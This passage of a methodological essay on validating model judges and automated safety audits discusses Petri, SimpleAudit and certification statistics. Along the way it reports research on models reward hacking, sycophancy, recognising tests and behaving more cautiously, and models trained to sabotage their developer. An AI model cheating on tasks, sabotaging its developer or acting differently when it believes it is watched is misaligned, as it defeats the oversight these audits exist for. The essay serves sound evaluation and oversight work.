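| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
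| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |

A team that used GPT-5.6 Sol without extra material would probably conclude that Grok 4.5 rarely cheats. The same auditor and target averaged 6.1 with benchmark transcripts, and the average was 9.1 with Grok 4.5 as the auditor.

The increase probably came from the auditor getting a better idea of which tasks lead a model to cheat, rather than from learning the target's weaknesses from the transcripts. In a follow-up experiment, Slater and colleagues gave the auditor only the abstract of the benchmark paper, which had accompanied the transcripts, and this reproduced most of the increase. When they used another study's descriptions of reward hacking, the transcripts no longer raised the scores from their own judges, though another set of codebases still lowered those scores in three of the four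 pairs.

The study found no consistent effect on sycophancy or on compliance with harmful instructions, but with about 20 audits per cell, it could have missed moderate effects. The three model judges agreed only moderately, with an alpha of 0.63 to 0.75. There were no human labels to check them against, so part of the change in scores could come from how the judges score different scenarios rather than from changes in the targets' behavior.

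Slater and colleagues recommend pilot runs with several auditors. For exploration, a team can go further and vary both the auditor and its material, because each combination may reveal something new and the team reads the transcripts anyway.

### When a search finds nothing

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which draws on Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4, lists two major challenges for such audits, one of which is validation, or checking whether the audit missed anything. An audit can miss a behaviour because no scenario provoked it, because the judge gave the transcript a low score, or because nobody read far enough down the list of transcripts.

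In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the automated audit ran about 2,400 investigations per model, three for each of about 770 seed instructions. If a behaviour appears in none of the flagged transcripts, the formula above gives an upper limit of 0.12% on how often it occurs in such investigations, assuming they are independent and the judge catches every case. If the judge catches only half the cases, the limit is 0.25%. If, in addition, the three runs of a seed always turn out the same, the effective sample size is only about 770, and the limit rises to about 0.8%.

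Even these limits apply only to the audit's scenarios, not to real use. According to the system card, a low score is not a strong guarantee, and the audit is certain to miss some very rare failures because it is much smaller than a full deployment.

Models can also recognise a test and behave more cautiously. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), more realistic scenarios and a filter for implausible auditor behaviour reduced the rate of visible test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%. Several targets also took fewer unrequested actions in the new scenarios, but the lower score didn't mean that they were safer. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that some targets had missed or ignored the opportunity to misbehave because it now came later and among more routine material.

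A failed audit can also look like one that found nothing. In one of Slater and colleagues' sycophancy runs, the auditor wrote its tool calls as plain text, so there was no conversation to judge and the run received the lowest possible score. Petri's judge also rates the quality of each audit, including whether the auditor carried out a valid scenario. Meridian Labs advises users to check these ratings before trusting the others.

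*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's auditing methods on three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. According to the later system card, the scores alone were not enough to distinguish some of the dangerous models from unreliable ones, so the result depended on human review. With only three saboteurs, the true detection rate could be as low as 44%, and none had been trained to hide its behaviour.

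### The number of findings is not a rate

The medicines team's 900 confirmed cases make up 0.9% of its traffic, but the true unsafe rate is 1%. With the strict threshold, the pharmacists would have confirmed only 726, and the drop might look like an improvement in the assistant. Any published rate therefore has to include an estimate of the unsafe cases that were missed.

Counts from exploration are even harder to interpret. Suppose a target deceives users in half of the scenarios that tempt it to, and never otherwise. If 10 of 100 seed instructions contain such a temptation, the judge will find deception in about 5% of transcripts. Adding 100 seeds without a temptation halves the rate to about 2.5%, though the target hasn't changed. Anthropic makes this point about Petri's scores and calls the mix of scenarios "largely arbitrary". It considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models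 that went through the same audit.

Averages also combine how often a behavior occurs with how serious it is. The Opus 4.6 system card gives the example of a model that provides detailed guidance on chemical weapons 25% of the time and another that always helps to sabotage a friend's birthday party. Both could get similar, middling scores for cooperation with misuse.

Gupta and colleagues recommend using Petri to discover a behaviour and then Bloom to measure how often it occurs. Bloom generates many scenarios for the chosen behaviour and reports the share that score 7 or higher. This rate applies only to the generated scenarios and depends on the judge. Measuring how often real users encounter the behaviour requires a sample of live traffic.

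### When readers trust the judge's explanation

False flags are acceptable in triage and exploration only if the people who read the transcripts make up their own minds. A judge's explanation can sway them, as when a tired pharmacist accepts its claim that a dose is above the licensed maximum without looking it up. If readers accept 5% of the 4,950 false flags, they add about 250 false findings to the 900 real ones, and more than a fifth of the confirmed cases are wrong.

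An explanation can also lead a reader to dismiss a real problem. The judge might flag a transcript, cite a harmless phrase as the reason, and miss a dangerous dose two messages later. A reader who checks only the cited phrase will reject the flag, and the team will count an unsafe transcript as a false alarm.

Petri's design reduces some of this risk. Its judge extracts quotations from the transcript before writing a summary from them, which Anthropic found made invented details much less common. The transcript viewer highlights the quoted passages, which makes reading much faster. But the judge chose those passages, so a reader who reads only those is checking the judge's evidence but not the rest of the transcript.

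For short transcripts, the pharmacists can label each one before opening the judge's explanation. The team can also mix the unflagged sample into the same queue, so that nobody knows which transcripts the judge flagged. Hiding the explanation is less practical for agent transcripts that run to tens of thousands of words. For these, the reader can use the quotations to find the relevant passage, but should also read the text around it.

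The team can measure how much the explanations influence its readers. Two pharmacists read the same 200 flagged transcripts, one with the explanation and one without, and swap roles halfway through. Suppose they confirm 50 as unsafe with the explanation and 30 without it. A third pharmacist, who sees no explanations, then checks the disputed transcripts against the official product information. If most of these are safe, the explanations are misleading the readers and the team should hide them. If most are unsafe, the explanations are helping readers notice problems they would otherwise miss.

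## Comparing models when no expert labels exist

Suppose a Norwegian public agency wants to choose the safer of two language models for answering citizens' questions, but nobody has labelled safety data in Norwegian. NorEval, a collection of 24 Norwegian test sets, has no safety component, and LinguaSafe, a safety benchmark in twelve languages, doesn't include Norwegian. Without reference labels, the agency can't calculate a judge's sensitivity or specificity, so it can't correct the judge's counts.

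English results are a poor substitute for results in another language. When Gautam and colleagues tested the 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3 on health scenarios, Qwen led by 46 points out of 100 in English but by only 6 in Norwegian. The two sets of scenarios probably differed in more than language, but a buyer who saw only the English scores would expect a far bigger gap in Norwegian than the test found.

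Most of these researchers work at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, and they built a tool called SimpleAudit for this situation. Like Petri, it has an auditor model that converses with the target and a judge that grades the conversation, but every candidate goes through the same fixed set of scenarios. The tool's documentation, Simula's *SimpleAudit*, lists five grades: pass (4 points), low (3), medium (2), high (1) and critical (0). The score is

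100 × total points / (4 × number of scenarios).

SimpleAudit also reports the critical rate, the share of scenarios with 0 points, because an average can hide severe failures. Over eight scenarios, a model with eight minor issues scores 75, and so does a model with six passes and two critical failures.

Gautam and colleagues use three tests in place of agreement with experts. They ran the tests on eight Norwegian scenarios, with Qwen3.5 models of 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters as the targets.

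### Separating safe models from unsafe copies

The researchers compared each target with an "abliterated" copy, a version altered internally to stop it from refusing harmful requests. A useful safety score should be lower for the copy, even though the copy is about as capable as the original.

The researchers ran each model ten times and calculated the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). Here, AUROC is the share of all 100 pairs of runs, one from each model, in which the original model's run scores higher. With the two larger local models (35 and 122 billion parameters) as auditors and judges, AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 1.00. The 95% interval for the lowest value was 0.71 to 1.00. Several perfect results have an interval of 1.00 to 1.00, which understates the uncertainty. The researchers calculated the intervals by resampling the same ten runs of each model, and if the two models' scores don't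 overlap in those runs, they can't overlap in any resample.

The contrast is also crude. Abliteration removes refusals, so a program that counted phrases like "I can't help with that" would probably pass, but it would be useless to the medicines team, which is looking for wrong doses. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that their contrast covers only refusal-related safety. The medicines team could build a more relevant contrast by giving a copy of its assistant an outdated dose table. It could then alter only one dose in ten to find out how small a difference the score still detects.

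Small differences are much harder to detect than large ones. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, a model that is 30 points better will win practically every comparison of single runs, but a model that is 2 points better will win only about 61% of them.

### How much of the variation comes from the target

Scores could also differ because of the auditor or the judge. Gautam and colleagues tried many combinations of the three models and calculated partial eta squared for each role:

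partial eta squared = variation the role explains / (variation the role explains + variation no role explains).

It was 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. The three figures have different denominators, so 0.52 doesn't mean the target explained 52% of the variation. By these figures, the target explained 2.7 times as much variation as the auditor and 3.3 times as much as the judge. But the auditor and judge together explained about two-thirds as much as the target.

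The result also depends on the choice of targets. Half were abliterated copies, which spread the scores out. Among the three original models, the target still explained the most variation in scores, but the auditor and the judge together explained about four-fifths as much. Two candidates of the same size could easily be more alike than these three.

The analysis also assumes that a strict judge is equally strict with every target, so strictness cancels out in a comparison. It has no term for a judge that is stricter with one target than with another. If all the judges share the same preference, the analysis attributes it to the target, which makes the test easier to pass.

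### How many reruns are enough

For the third test, the researchers compared the average of a few runs with the average of all ten. For the original models, the two averages typically differed by 8.3 points with one run and 0.9 with nine. The researchers concluded that ten runs are enough.

Any ten runs would show this ninefold drop, however noisy they were, because leaving one out moves the average by exactly one-ninth of that run's distance from the original average. Here, that is 8.3 / 9, or about 0.9.

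The standard error is a better guide. In the comparison of Norwegian models below, the largest models' scores had a standard deviation of about 5 points between runs. The standard error is then 5 / √10, or 1.6 points, for a ten-run average and 2.2 points for the difference between two such averages. Ten runs are therefore enough to detect a difference of 6 points but not one of 3.

### The critical-miss rate

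Two judges can rank models in the same order even if one grades severe failures as minor. Gautam and colleagues therefore calculate a critical-miss rate: of the cases that GPT-5 graded critical or high, the share that a local judge graded low or pass.

The smallest judge downgraded 44% of severe cases, which would be 88 out of 200. The two larger local judges downgraded about 10%, or 20 out of 200. When GPT-5 graded the same transcripts a second time, it downgraded 4% of the cases it had first rated severe. The researchers treat this rate as the floor and suggest that it comes from variation between audits. But the transcripts were identical, so the variation must come from GPT-5's grading.

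The rate compares a local judge with GPT-5, not with an expert, so a failure that GPT-5 misses is not counted even if a Norwegian nurse would recognise it. The rate also ignores false alarms, so a judge that graded everything critical would score a perfect 0%. A rate of 10% means that a local judge mostly agrees with GPT-5 about which failures are severe, but it does not estimate how many severe failures the judge misses.

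The SimpleAudit team knows that this check is missing. In a funding proposal (Manifund's *SimpleAudit*), it calls the validity of such judges "largely unmeasured" and says it is "genuinely plausible" that they agree poorly with people. It plans to have two people label each of 500 conversations, which would take 100 to 120 hours and cost about $3,000. Doctors or lawyers would cost more, but a public agency could probably afford a smaller labeled set for its own two candidate models.

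### Which claims the scores can support

Gautam and colleagues set out in advance which claims a comparison can support, and what has to stay the same:

| Supported claim | What must stay the same | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| One model scores higher than another | Scenarios, rubric, auditor, judge, number of turns, sampling settings and number of reruns | That either model is safe in general |
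| The difference is concentrated in certain categories | Category definitions and the way of averaging | That the scenarios cover every hazard |
| The difference in critical rates crosses a threshold | The severity scale and the definition of a critical failure | Legal compliance or acceptability for deployment |
| The comparison depends on the judge | The transcripts, which a second judge regrades | Which judge is right |

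They also explicitly exclude deployment certification.

The auditor has to stay the same because changing it can alter the difference between two models as well as their scores. When Slater and colleagues gave the auditor GPT-5.6 Sol a codebase, the odds of a higher sycophancy score were multiplied by 0.28 for the target DeepSeek V4 Flash and by 3.58 for the target Grok 4.5. They treat results for single auditor-target pairs as descriptive only, but shifts like these could reverse a comparison.

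A stronger auditor isn't always better. With GPT-5 as the auditor, the differences between the safe targets' scores in the SimpleAudit study nearly disappeared. But an auditor that is too weak finds nothing. Michael Riegler, one of the researchers, calls this a "Goldilocks problem" in Simula's *Testing AI safety when no benchmarks exist*. The agency should choose its auditor before it sees any scores. Otherwise it could pick, even unintentionally, the one that favours the model it already prefers.

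### Choosing between Borealis and Gemma 3

Gautam and colleagues then compared two real candidates, Google's Gemma 3 and the National Library of Norway's Borealis, which is built on Gemma 3. They used 36 Norwegian scenarios and ten runs, with the 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 as both auditor and judge. The table shows Borealis's results minus Gemma 3's in percentage points, so a positive score difference or a negative critical-rate difference favours Borealis.

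| Size (billion parameters) | Score, all scenarios | Critical rate, all scenarios | Score, language scenarios | Critical rate, language scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.8 | −2.5 | −1.2 | +3.8 |
| 4 | +14.2 | −23.9 | +4.1 | −7.5 |
| 12 | +7.0 | −4.7 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| 27 | +6.0 | −7.5 | +1.6 | +3.8 |

Borealis leads overall at every size, though its lead at the smallest size is within the noise. On the language scenarios, the largest Borealis scores slightly higher than Gemma but has more critical failures. That last result rests on very little data. The percentages are consistent with eight language scenarios run ten times each, so 3.8 points would be three conversations out of 80.

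The comparison doesn't show that either model is good enough. The largest Borealis scored highest of all, but averaged only 43.7 out of 100, passed 21.7% of the scenarios and critically failed 15.3%. These figures also depend on how hard the auditor pushes and, like Petri's scores, don't measure how often a model fails in real use.

The researchers' own rule is that a different set of scenarios makes a new instrument. They ran the three tests on eight scenarios and the comparison on 36, so most of the 36 haven't been through the tests. They also had too few sets to estimate how much the choice of scenarios affects the scores.

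Later results suggest that the choice of scenarios matters. Researchers tested 21 models with SimpleAudit for an August 2026 report, described in Simula's *State of AI in Norway*. In health scenarios, Borealis models scored up to 22.8 points higher than the Gemma models they were built on. But the two largest Borealis models scored 3.5 to 5.1 points lower than Gemma at resisting a user who confidently insists on something false. An agency whose users often arrive with wrong beliefs might reasonably prefer Gemma.

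### Petri as a scoring instrument

Gautam and colleagues also applied the three tests to Petri, which Anthropic designed for exploration. They looked for at least one of its 38 dimensions that could serve as a comparative score and followed three through the tests.

"Concerning" passed both tests. It separated original models from their abliterated copies with an AUROC of at least 0.99, and the target explained more of the variation in scores than the auditor or the judge did. "Unprompted bizarre behavior" failed the first test, with AUROCs of 0.83, 0.39 and 0.54 for the three target sizes, where 0.5 is chance. "Admirable" failed the second because the judge explained more of the variation than the target did (partial eta squared of 0.26 versus 0.20).

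Of the 38 dimensions, 13 never registered anything in these scenarios, and another 8 registered something in fewer than 5% of transcripts. Only 14 clearly reflected a difference in safety or size. A team that uses Petri to compare models therefore has to choose its dimension before seeing the results. Otherwise, it can probably find one among the 14 on which its preferred model wins.

### When the judge errs differently on the two models

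A judge can err differently on the two models, as with the apologetic assistant, and the three tests can miss this. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applies a result from epidemiology: the error in a comparison depends on the difference between the two groups' signed errors, not on overall accuracy. A group's signed error is its flagged share minus its true share.

Suppose two assistants each give 100 unsafe answers out of 1,000:

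| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers missed | 10 | 60 |
| Safe answers flagged | 60 | 10 |
| Judge's accuracy | 93% | 93% |
| Flagged share | 15% | 5% |
| Signed error | +5 points | −5 points |

The assistants are equally safe and the judge is equally accurate on both, but B appears three times as safe as A.

The Norwegian comparison could have a similar problem. If the judge treats fluent Norwegian as a sign of a competent answer, it will score Borealis too high. None of the three tests would detect this bias, because the judge would repeat it in every run and could still separate originals from abliterated copies. The comparison of Qwen with Gemma has a more obvious weakness, because the judge was a Qwen model.

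Detecting such a bias takes some expert labels on both candidates. Experts who don't know which model wrote an answer could label 100 random conversations from each model, which takes about 20 hours at six minutes per conversation. The agency then compares the judge's signed errors on the two models. With error rates like those in the table, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 7 points, so the check would usually reveal a bias of 10 points but would usually miss one of 3 points.

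### Why 1,500 audits can count as fewer than 250

An automated audit can produce thousands of scores, but treating each one as a separate observation can be misleading, as Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *Alignment Forecasting*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on several versions of a chat data set, including one with suspicious examples filtered out. They then used Petri to audit each resulting model 1,500 times, with 100 seed instructions for each of 15 failure modes, such as deception and sycophancy.

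Audits of the same failure mode tend to produce similar results, so the hundredth audit of sycophancy adds less information than the first audit of a new failure mode. Allowing for this made the intervals 2.6 to 3.3 times wider. The model trained on filtered data scored 0.09 points worse than the original GPT-4.1 on Petri's 10-point scale, with an interval from −0.20 to +0.40. None of the models differed reliably from the original.

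For groups of equal size, the interval widens by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where m is the number of audits per group and ρ is the correlation between audits in the same group. With 100 audits per group, a correlation of only 0.06 to 0.10 produces the widening that Chen, Lee and colleagues found. Their 1,500 audits contained about as much information as 140 to 220 independent ones.

More seed instructions for the same failure modes would hardly help. At a correlation of 0.08, 1,500 audits give about as much information as 168 independent ones. Doubling the seeds for each failure mode raises that number to 177, while doubling the number of failure modes raises it to 336.

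Giving both models the same seeds helps because the team can compare them seed by seed, which cancels out the difficulty of each seed. In a paired comparison, the model trained on filtered data scored 0.12 points better than one trained on a random half of the data, with an interval from −0.25 to −0.01 that accounts for the grouping. The result is still borderline, since intervals based on only 15 groups tend to be somewhat too narrow.

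The agency can calculate a suitable interval in three steps:

1. It runs both candidates on the same scenarios and averages the difference for each scenario over the reruns.
2. It draws scenarios at random, with replacement, until it has as many as in the original set, and averages their differences. If related scenarios form groups, it draws whole groups instead.
3. It repeats the second step several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the averages.

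For Borealis and Gemma, this means resampling 36 scenarios rather than 360 conversations per model. An interval based only on reruns shows whether Borealis would keep its lead on the same 36 scenarios. To claim that it would also lead on other questions from citizens, the agency needs both the wider interval and scenarios that resemble what citizens ask.

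## Why a judge's verdict does not by itself certify a safety claim

Borealis could beat Gemma 3 in every comparison and still be unsafe to deploy. Gautam and colleagues rule out using SimpleAudit's scores for certification. Certifying a system means claiming, without reference to any other system, that it fails less often than a stated limit in a stated domain, based on evidence that other people can rely on and check.

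For the medicines assistant, such a claim might read: "In English conversations with adults about the 200 most prescribed drugs, this version gives unsafe advice less than once in 10,000 conversations, with 95% confidence." Without the limit, nobody could say which result would refute the claim. Without the domain, someone who asks in Polish about a new drug might assume the certificate covers the answer. And if outsiders can't check the evidence, a hospital that buys the assistant can only trust the team.

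The domain also determines which statistic the team needs. AI 800-3, a report from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A certificate must be based on the second figure, which is usually less certain.

### How many trials the claim needs

Suppose the team has fixed the problems it found and now believes that the assistant meets the limit of 1 in 10,000. The simplest test has three steps:

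1. The team draws conversations at random from the stated domain, and the judge grades them.
2. The pharmacists read every conversation that the judge flags.
3. The team makes the claim only if the pharmacists confirm no failure.

If the true failure rate is p and the judge's sensitivity is s, each conversation has a chance of p × s of producing a confirmed failure. The earlier calculation for a sample without failures, with p × s in place of the false omission rate, then gives the number of independent conversations needed for 95% confidence:

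n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p × s), or about 3 / (p × s).

| Judge | Conversations needed, with no confirmed failure | Safe ones falsely flagged | Time to read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 30,000 | 0 | none |
| Sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.95 | 33,300 | 1,665 | 83 hours |
| Sensitivity 0.10, specificity 0.95 | 300,000 | 15,000 | 750 hours |
| Sensitivity unknown | no number is enough | | |

The second row is the best case for using a judge. The pharmacists would need 1,500 hours to read 30,000 conversations without one, and the judge would save them about 94% of that work.

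However, the sensitivity of 0.90 is only an estimate from the judge catching 90 of 100 unsafe transcripts, a result that is also compatible with a sensitivity of 0.83. To be 95% confident in the whole claim, the team can allow a 2.5% chance of error for the sensitivity and 2.5% for the failure rate. It then needs about 44,700 conversations.

The test is also hard to pass. An assistant that fails once in 20,000 conversations, half the rate the claim allows, has a 22% chance of getting through 33,300 conversations without a confirmed failure. If it fails once in 100,000, the chance is 74%. A team that expects an occasional failure can plan a larger test that allows one, which takes about 52,700 conversations. It has to choose this plan beforehand, because extending a test after a failure makes it more likely that the assistant passes by luck.

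### Why the figure of 0.90 may not apply

The calculation is only as accurate as the sensitivity estimate it uses, and there are several reasons to doubt that the judge's sensitivity is 0.90 for the failures the certificate covers.

The failures are too rare to collect by random sampling. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the pharmacists would have to read about a million conversations to find 100 failures, which would take 50,000 hours. By then they would have measured the failure rate directly and wouldn't need the judge. In practice, the team gets its unsafe examples from other sources, such as past incidents or an older version of the assistant, so the sensitivity of 0.90 applies only to those examples.

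Some kinds of failure will be missing from the validation set. Suppose a newly licensed drug interacts dangerously with a common painkiller, and no validation example involves it. If the judge catches only 10% of these failures, 33,300 conversations with no flagged failures rule out only a rate above about 1 in 1,100, which is nine times the limit. If nobody knows how many it catches, the test puts no upper bound on their rate. A larger test doesn't solve this, because a judge with zero sensitivity to these failures would be expected to detect none, however many conversations it reviewed.

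The team can't get a random sample of failures this rare. Such a sample would avoid the problem because it would include rare kinds of failure in proportion, so the overall sensitivity would account for them. Even then, a kind that makes up 3% of all failures would be absent from about 5% of samples of 100 failures.

Development makes the remaining failures harder for the judge to find. In the earlier example, the assistant gave 1,000 unsafe answers in 100,000, and the judge caught 900. If the team removes the causes of all 900, the new version still gives the 100 unsafe answers that the judge missed, a rate of 1 in 1,000. If the judge still misses them, its sensitivity to the remaining failures is zero. The pharmacists then confirm no failures in 33,300 conversations, and the formula with a sensitivity of 0.90 gives a rate below 1 in 10,000. The true rate is ten times that limit. In practice,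 misses are partly random, so the judge would catch some of these failures on a second look. Its sensitivity would still fall, and the team couldn't measure the drop with the old validation set.

Developers often run the same tests on many snapshots of a model during training, make changes in response, and release a snapshot once it passes. Passing is a condition of release, so it is much weaker evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere. Repeated testing also makes it more likely that some snapshot will pass by luck. Suppose a developer tests up to 20 snapshots, each with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 conversations, using fresh conversations each time. Each has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

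A developer can reduce this problem by keeping some tests out of training and by searching for new failures rather than rerunning a fixed list. Records of earlier snapshots also help, since a model that had learned to hide a behaviour would probably have shown it earlier. But if the model fails a reserved test and the developer repairs it in response, that test has guided development too, and a new test is needed to support the final claim.

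The judge and the target may share mistakes, such as an outdated maximum dose, and grading more conversations will not reveal them. Using a judge from another company may not help if both companies trained on the same outdated web pages.

Some failures may never appear in a test, because a target may behave more carefully when it recognises that it is being tested. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, adds that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so searching for remarks like "this looks like a test" can't rule the problem out.

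The provider may also update the certified system's model without notice after the test. According to the Network's guidance, different providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. The certificate then no longer describes the system in use. If the judge changes, its measured sensitivity is no longer valid either.

The team knows how often its judge misses failures like the ones it has labelled, but the certificate concerns every failure in the domain. Supporting the certificate therefore takes assumptions from outside the test, such as that the labelled failures include every important kind. *The limits of black box evaluations* argues more generally that evaluations don't suffice without supporting assumptions.

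### Experts and other instruments make mistakes too

Human reviewers may be no better than a model judge. The Rwandan doctors agreed with each other at a weighted kappa of only 0.32, and a pharmacist who reads a thousand transcripts in a week will miss some failures. If pharmacists miss 10% of failures, they also need about 33,300 conversations to support the claim, and hardly anyone measures their miss rate.

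This reply is largely right. The arithmetic applies to any grader, and it would be unfair to require measured error rates from a judge while assuming that experts are perfect. But experts make different mistakes than a judge does. A pharmacist can look up the dose in the official product information, notice a danger that isn't in the rubric, and answer questions about the decision later. If measurements showed that a judge was more sensitive than the pharmacists to a given kind of failure, the team should prefer the judge for that kind.

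Judges may also keep improving, but their quality currently depends heavily on the subject. RAND says existing judges can disagree with experts, particularly in specialised scientific or safety-critical domains. On TASTE, a benchmark of AI safety research proposals, the tested model agreed with experienced researchers in 60% of cases, according to Business Standard. Choosing at random between two proposals would give about 50%, and other researchers agreed in an estimated 77% of cases. These proposals are unusually hard to judge, and a current model may well do much better on medicine doses.

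Improving the judge only slightly reduces the number of trials needed. Raising its sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.99 lowers the number of conversations from 33,300 to 30,300, because most of them are needed to catch a rare event and have little to do with the judge's errors. To show with 95% confidence that the judge's sensitivity is at least 0.99, the team would also need to test it on 299 unsafe examples without a single miss. It would be more valuable to have a judge that recognises kinds of failure nobody has listed. A judge that checks the product information would at least no longer repeat the target's mistake about the dose. With either change, the team would still need to test the judge on failures that resemble the remaining ones.

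A stronger reply is that certification does not require perfect instruments. A shop scale can be off by a few grams, but customers rely on it because an inspector has checked it against reference weights, the law limits its error, and the seller may use it only within a certain range. Doctors also routinely use screening tests with known error rates.

An imperfect judge can help certify a safety claim if the team knows what errors it makes across the full range of cases it will judge. The range is easy to define for a weighing scale, because every load has a weight. It is much harder to define for "unsafe advice", which includes failures that nobody has thought of. A target trained or selected with the judge's help may also have the kinds of failures the judge tends to miss, whereas nobody selects a scale's loads for being weighed wrongly.

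### What a judge needs to serve in a certified method

The comparison with the scale suggests narrowing the claim and using the judge as one instrument among several. The medicines team could do this as follows.

1. **List the failures the judge covers.** "Recommends more than the licensed maximum dose of one of the 200 listed drugs" is a suitable entry. "Gives unsafe advice" is too open.
2. **Measure sensitivity for each kind.** With 100 examples of a kind and 90 caught, the team uses the lower limit of 0.83 and needs about 44,700 conversations. If the judge caught only 2 of 10 missing pregnancy warnings, that kind stays off the list until the judge improves and the team has tested it again.
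3. **Freeze both systems.** The certificate names the exact versions of the target and the judge, and it lapses when the target changes.
4. **Give the final test to someone else.** An outside party holds the test conversations and runs them once, with the pass rule in writing beforehand. It also records how many earlier versions took a test of this kind.
5. **Add blind controls.** The outside party mixes 100 conversations with known dose errors into the others. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 would catch fewer than 83 of them only about 1% of the time, so a result that low means that something has changed and the test has to stop.
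6. **Use other instruments for the rest.** Code compares doses with the licensed maximum, the pharmacists read a random sample of conversations whatever the judge's verdict, and the team collects reports of harm after release.

The sixth step supports a second, weaker claim. If the pharmacists spend 150 hours reading 3,000 random conversations and find nothing unsafe of any kind, the upper limit on the rate of unsafe conversations is about 1 in 1,000, provided they miss nothing. The certificate can then state a limit of 1 in 10,000 for dose errors, for which the judge's sensitivity has been measured, and 1 in 1,000 for everything else.

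That certificate is less impressive than one for overall safety, but a hospital could act on it, for instance by letting the assistant answer questions about doses and referring questions about pregnancy to a person.

### What official guidance asks of automated grading

The most specific official advice on judges comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. Its guidance is for third-party evaluators, who test models for businesses and governments. The Network asks them to check judges against human judgments on a representative sample, and to keep judges' logs along with the model versions, prompts and scoring settings. It also suggests using several judges or rubrics, and techniques such as prediction-powered inference.

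The Network also wants evaluators to decide deliberately whether to automate grading, because automation tends to favour whatever a machine can score easily. A team evaluating advice about medicines might measure wrong doses, which are simple to detect, and neglect bad advice about when to see a doctor. The guidance describes automated evaluations as particularly valuable "as a baseline or screening tool" alongside periodic human review.

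Validating a judge on a representative sample is not enough for a safety certificate when failures are rare. If 1 in 10,000 conversations contains a failure, a representative sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none. An evaluator could use such a sample to estimate the judge's specificity, but not its sensitivity. The evaluator therefore also needs a second sample with many failures, and has to argue that those failures resemble the real ones.

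The guidance isn't meant for certification. It mainly covers tests of what a model can do. It leaves out tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, tests of safeguards, and the interpretation of results, all of which the medicines team would need.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes AI 800-2, a voluntary draft on how to set objectives, run automated benchmarks and report the results. The draft was open for public comment until 31 March 2026. NIST notes that automated benchmarks "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". A broader draft followed in August, which NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents as a framework for testing and validating AI systems. NIST notes there that requirements and methods vary significantly between fields, which is one more reason for a certificate to name its domain.

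*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a statistical framework that models each score as the result of several influences at once, such as who graded the answer, how long it was and which model wrote it. A team with scores from both pharmacists and the judge can use it to estimate whether the judge is more lenient than the pharmacists, and whether longer answers gain more from the judge than from people. The same analysis estimates how the targets compare, and UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial* presents this combination as the framework's main advantage. The framework would work well for comparing two assistants. Its use for a certificate is limited because, like any analysis of labelled data, it can't estimate a bias on kinds of answers that nobody has labelled.

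UK AISI says in its advice on question-and-answer tests that grading can be largely automated for responses that are typically 100 to 400 words long. It would always combine such tests with other methods, such as longer tasks or randomised trials with people, to fully assess a system's capabilities.

According to the Network's guidance, Appendix 3 of the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires an evaluation as a whole to have internal validity, external validity (whether results carry over to real conditions) and reproducibility. A judge can make an evaluation fail any of these requirements. Its errors can distort the result, the validation set may not resemble real use, and a hosted judge may no longer exist when someone tries to repeat the test.

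ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, covers laboratories of every kind, so it does not mention language models, but its general rules fit a judge well. A laboratory has to show that a method it developed itself is fit for the intended use, evaluate the uncertainty of its measurements, and validate the method again if a change affects the original validation. A laboratory that used a judge under this standard would need most of the evidence described in the earlier sections. Accreditation would show that the laboratory works competently with a defined method, but not that the method covers every dangerous kind of answer.

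### What developers and outside evaluators do

Anthropic, which published recommendations for safety evaluations on 13 November 2026, writes that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company's three priorities for developers are to decide what a test should measure before running it, check AI graders against people's verdicts, and state how uncertain the results are.

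According to Business Standard, Anthropic also says that judges may overlook harmful information, favour longer answers, prefer models from their own developer, or rate a harmful answer as safe because it includes a warning. This last weakness would be serious for the medicines judge, since nearly every answer about drugs contains a warning.

Another recommendation is to test whole conversations and fail the model if any response is inappropriate. This matches how users experience harm, but it gives the judge more chances to raise a false alarm. If a judge graded each of ten responses separately, with a specificity of 0.95 and independent errors, it would fail 40% of conversations in which every response was fine. A team that adopts this rule should therefore measure its judge's error rates on whole conversations.

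These recommendations describe a sound evaluation, which is necessary but not sufficient to certify a safety claim. Companies also use judges for ordinary product work, where the stakes are lower. Anthropic describes how Descript, which makes video-editing software, moved from manual grading to model-based graders that use its product team's criteria and that people periodically calibrate. An error there might result in a badly cut video, and the team can correct it in the next release.

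Developers usually publish safety results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* notes that these cards often give few details about how the developer reached the results. Without those details, a reader can't do any of the calculations above.

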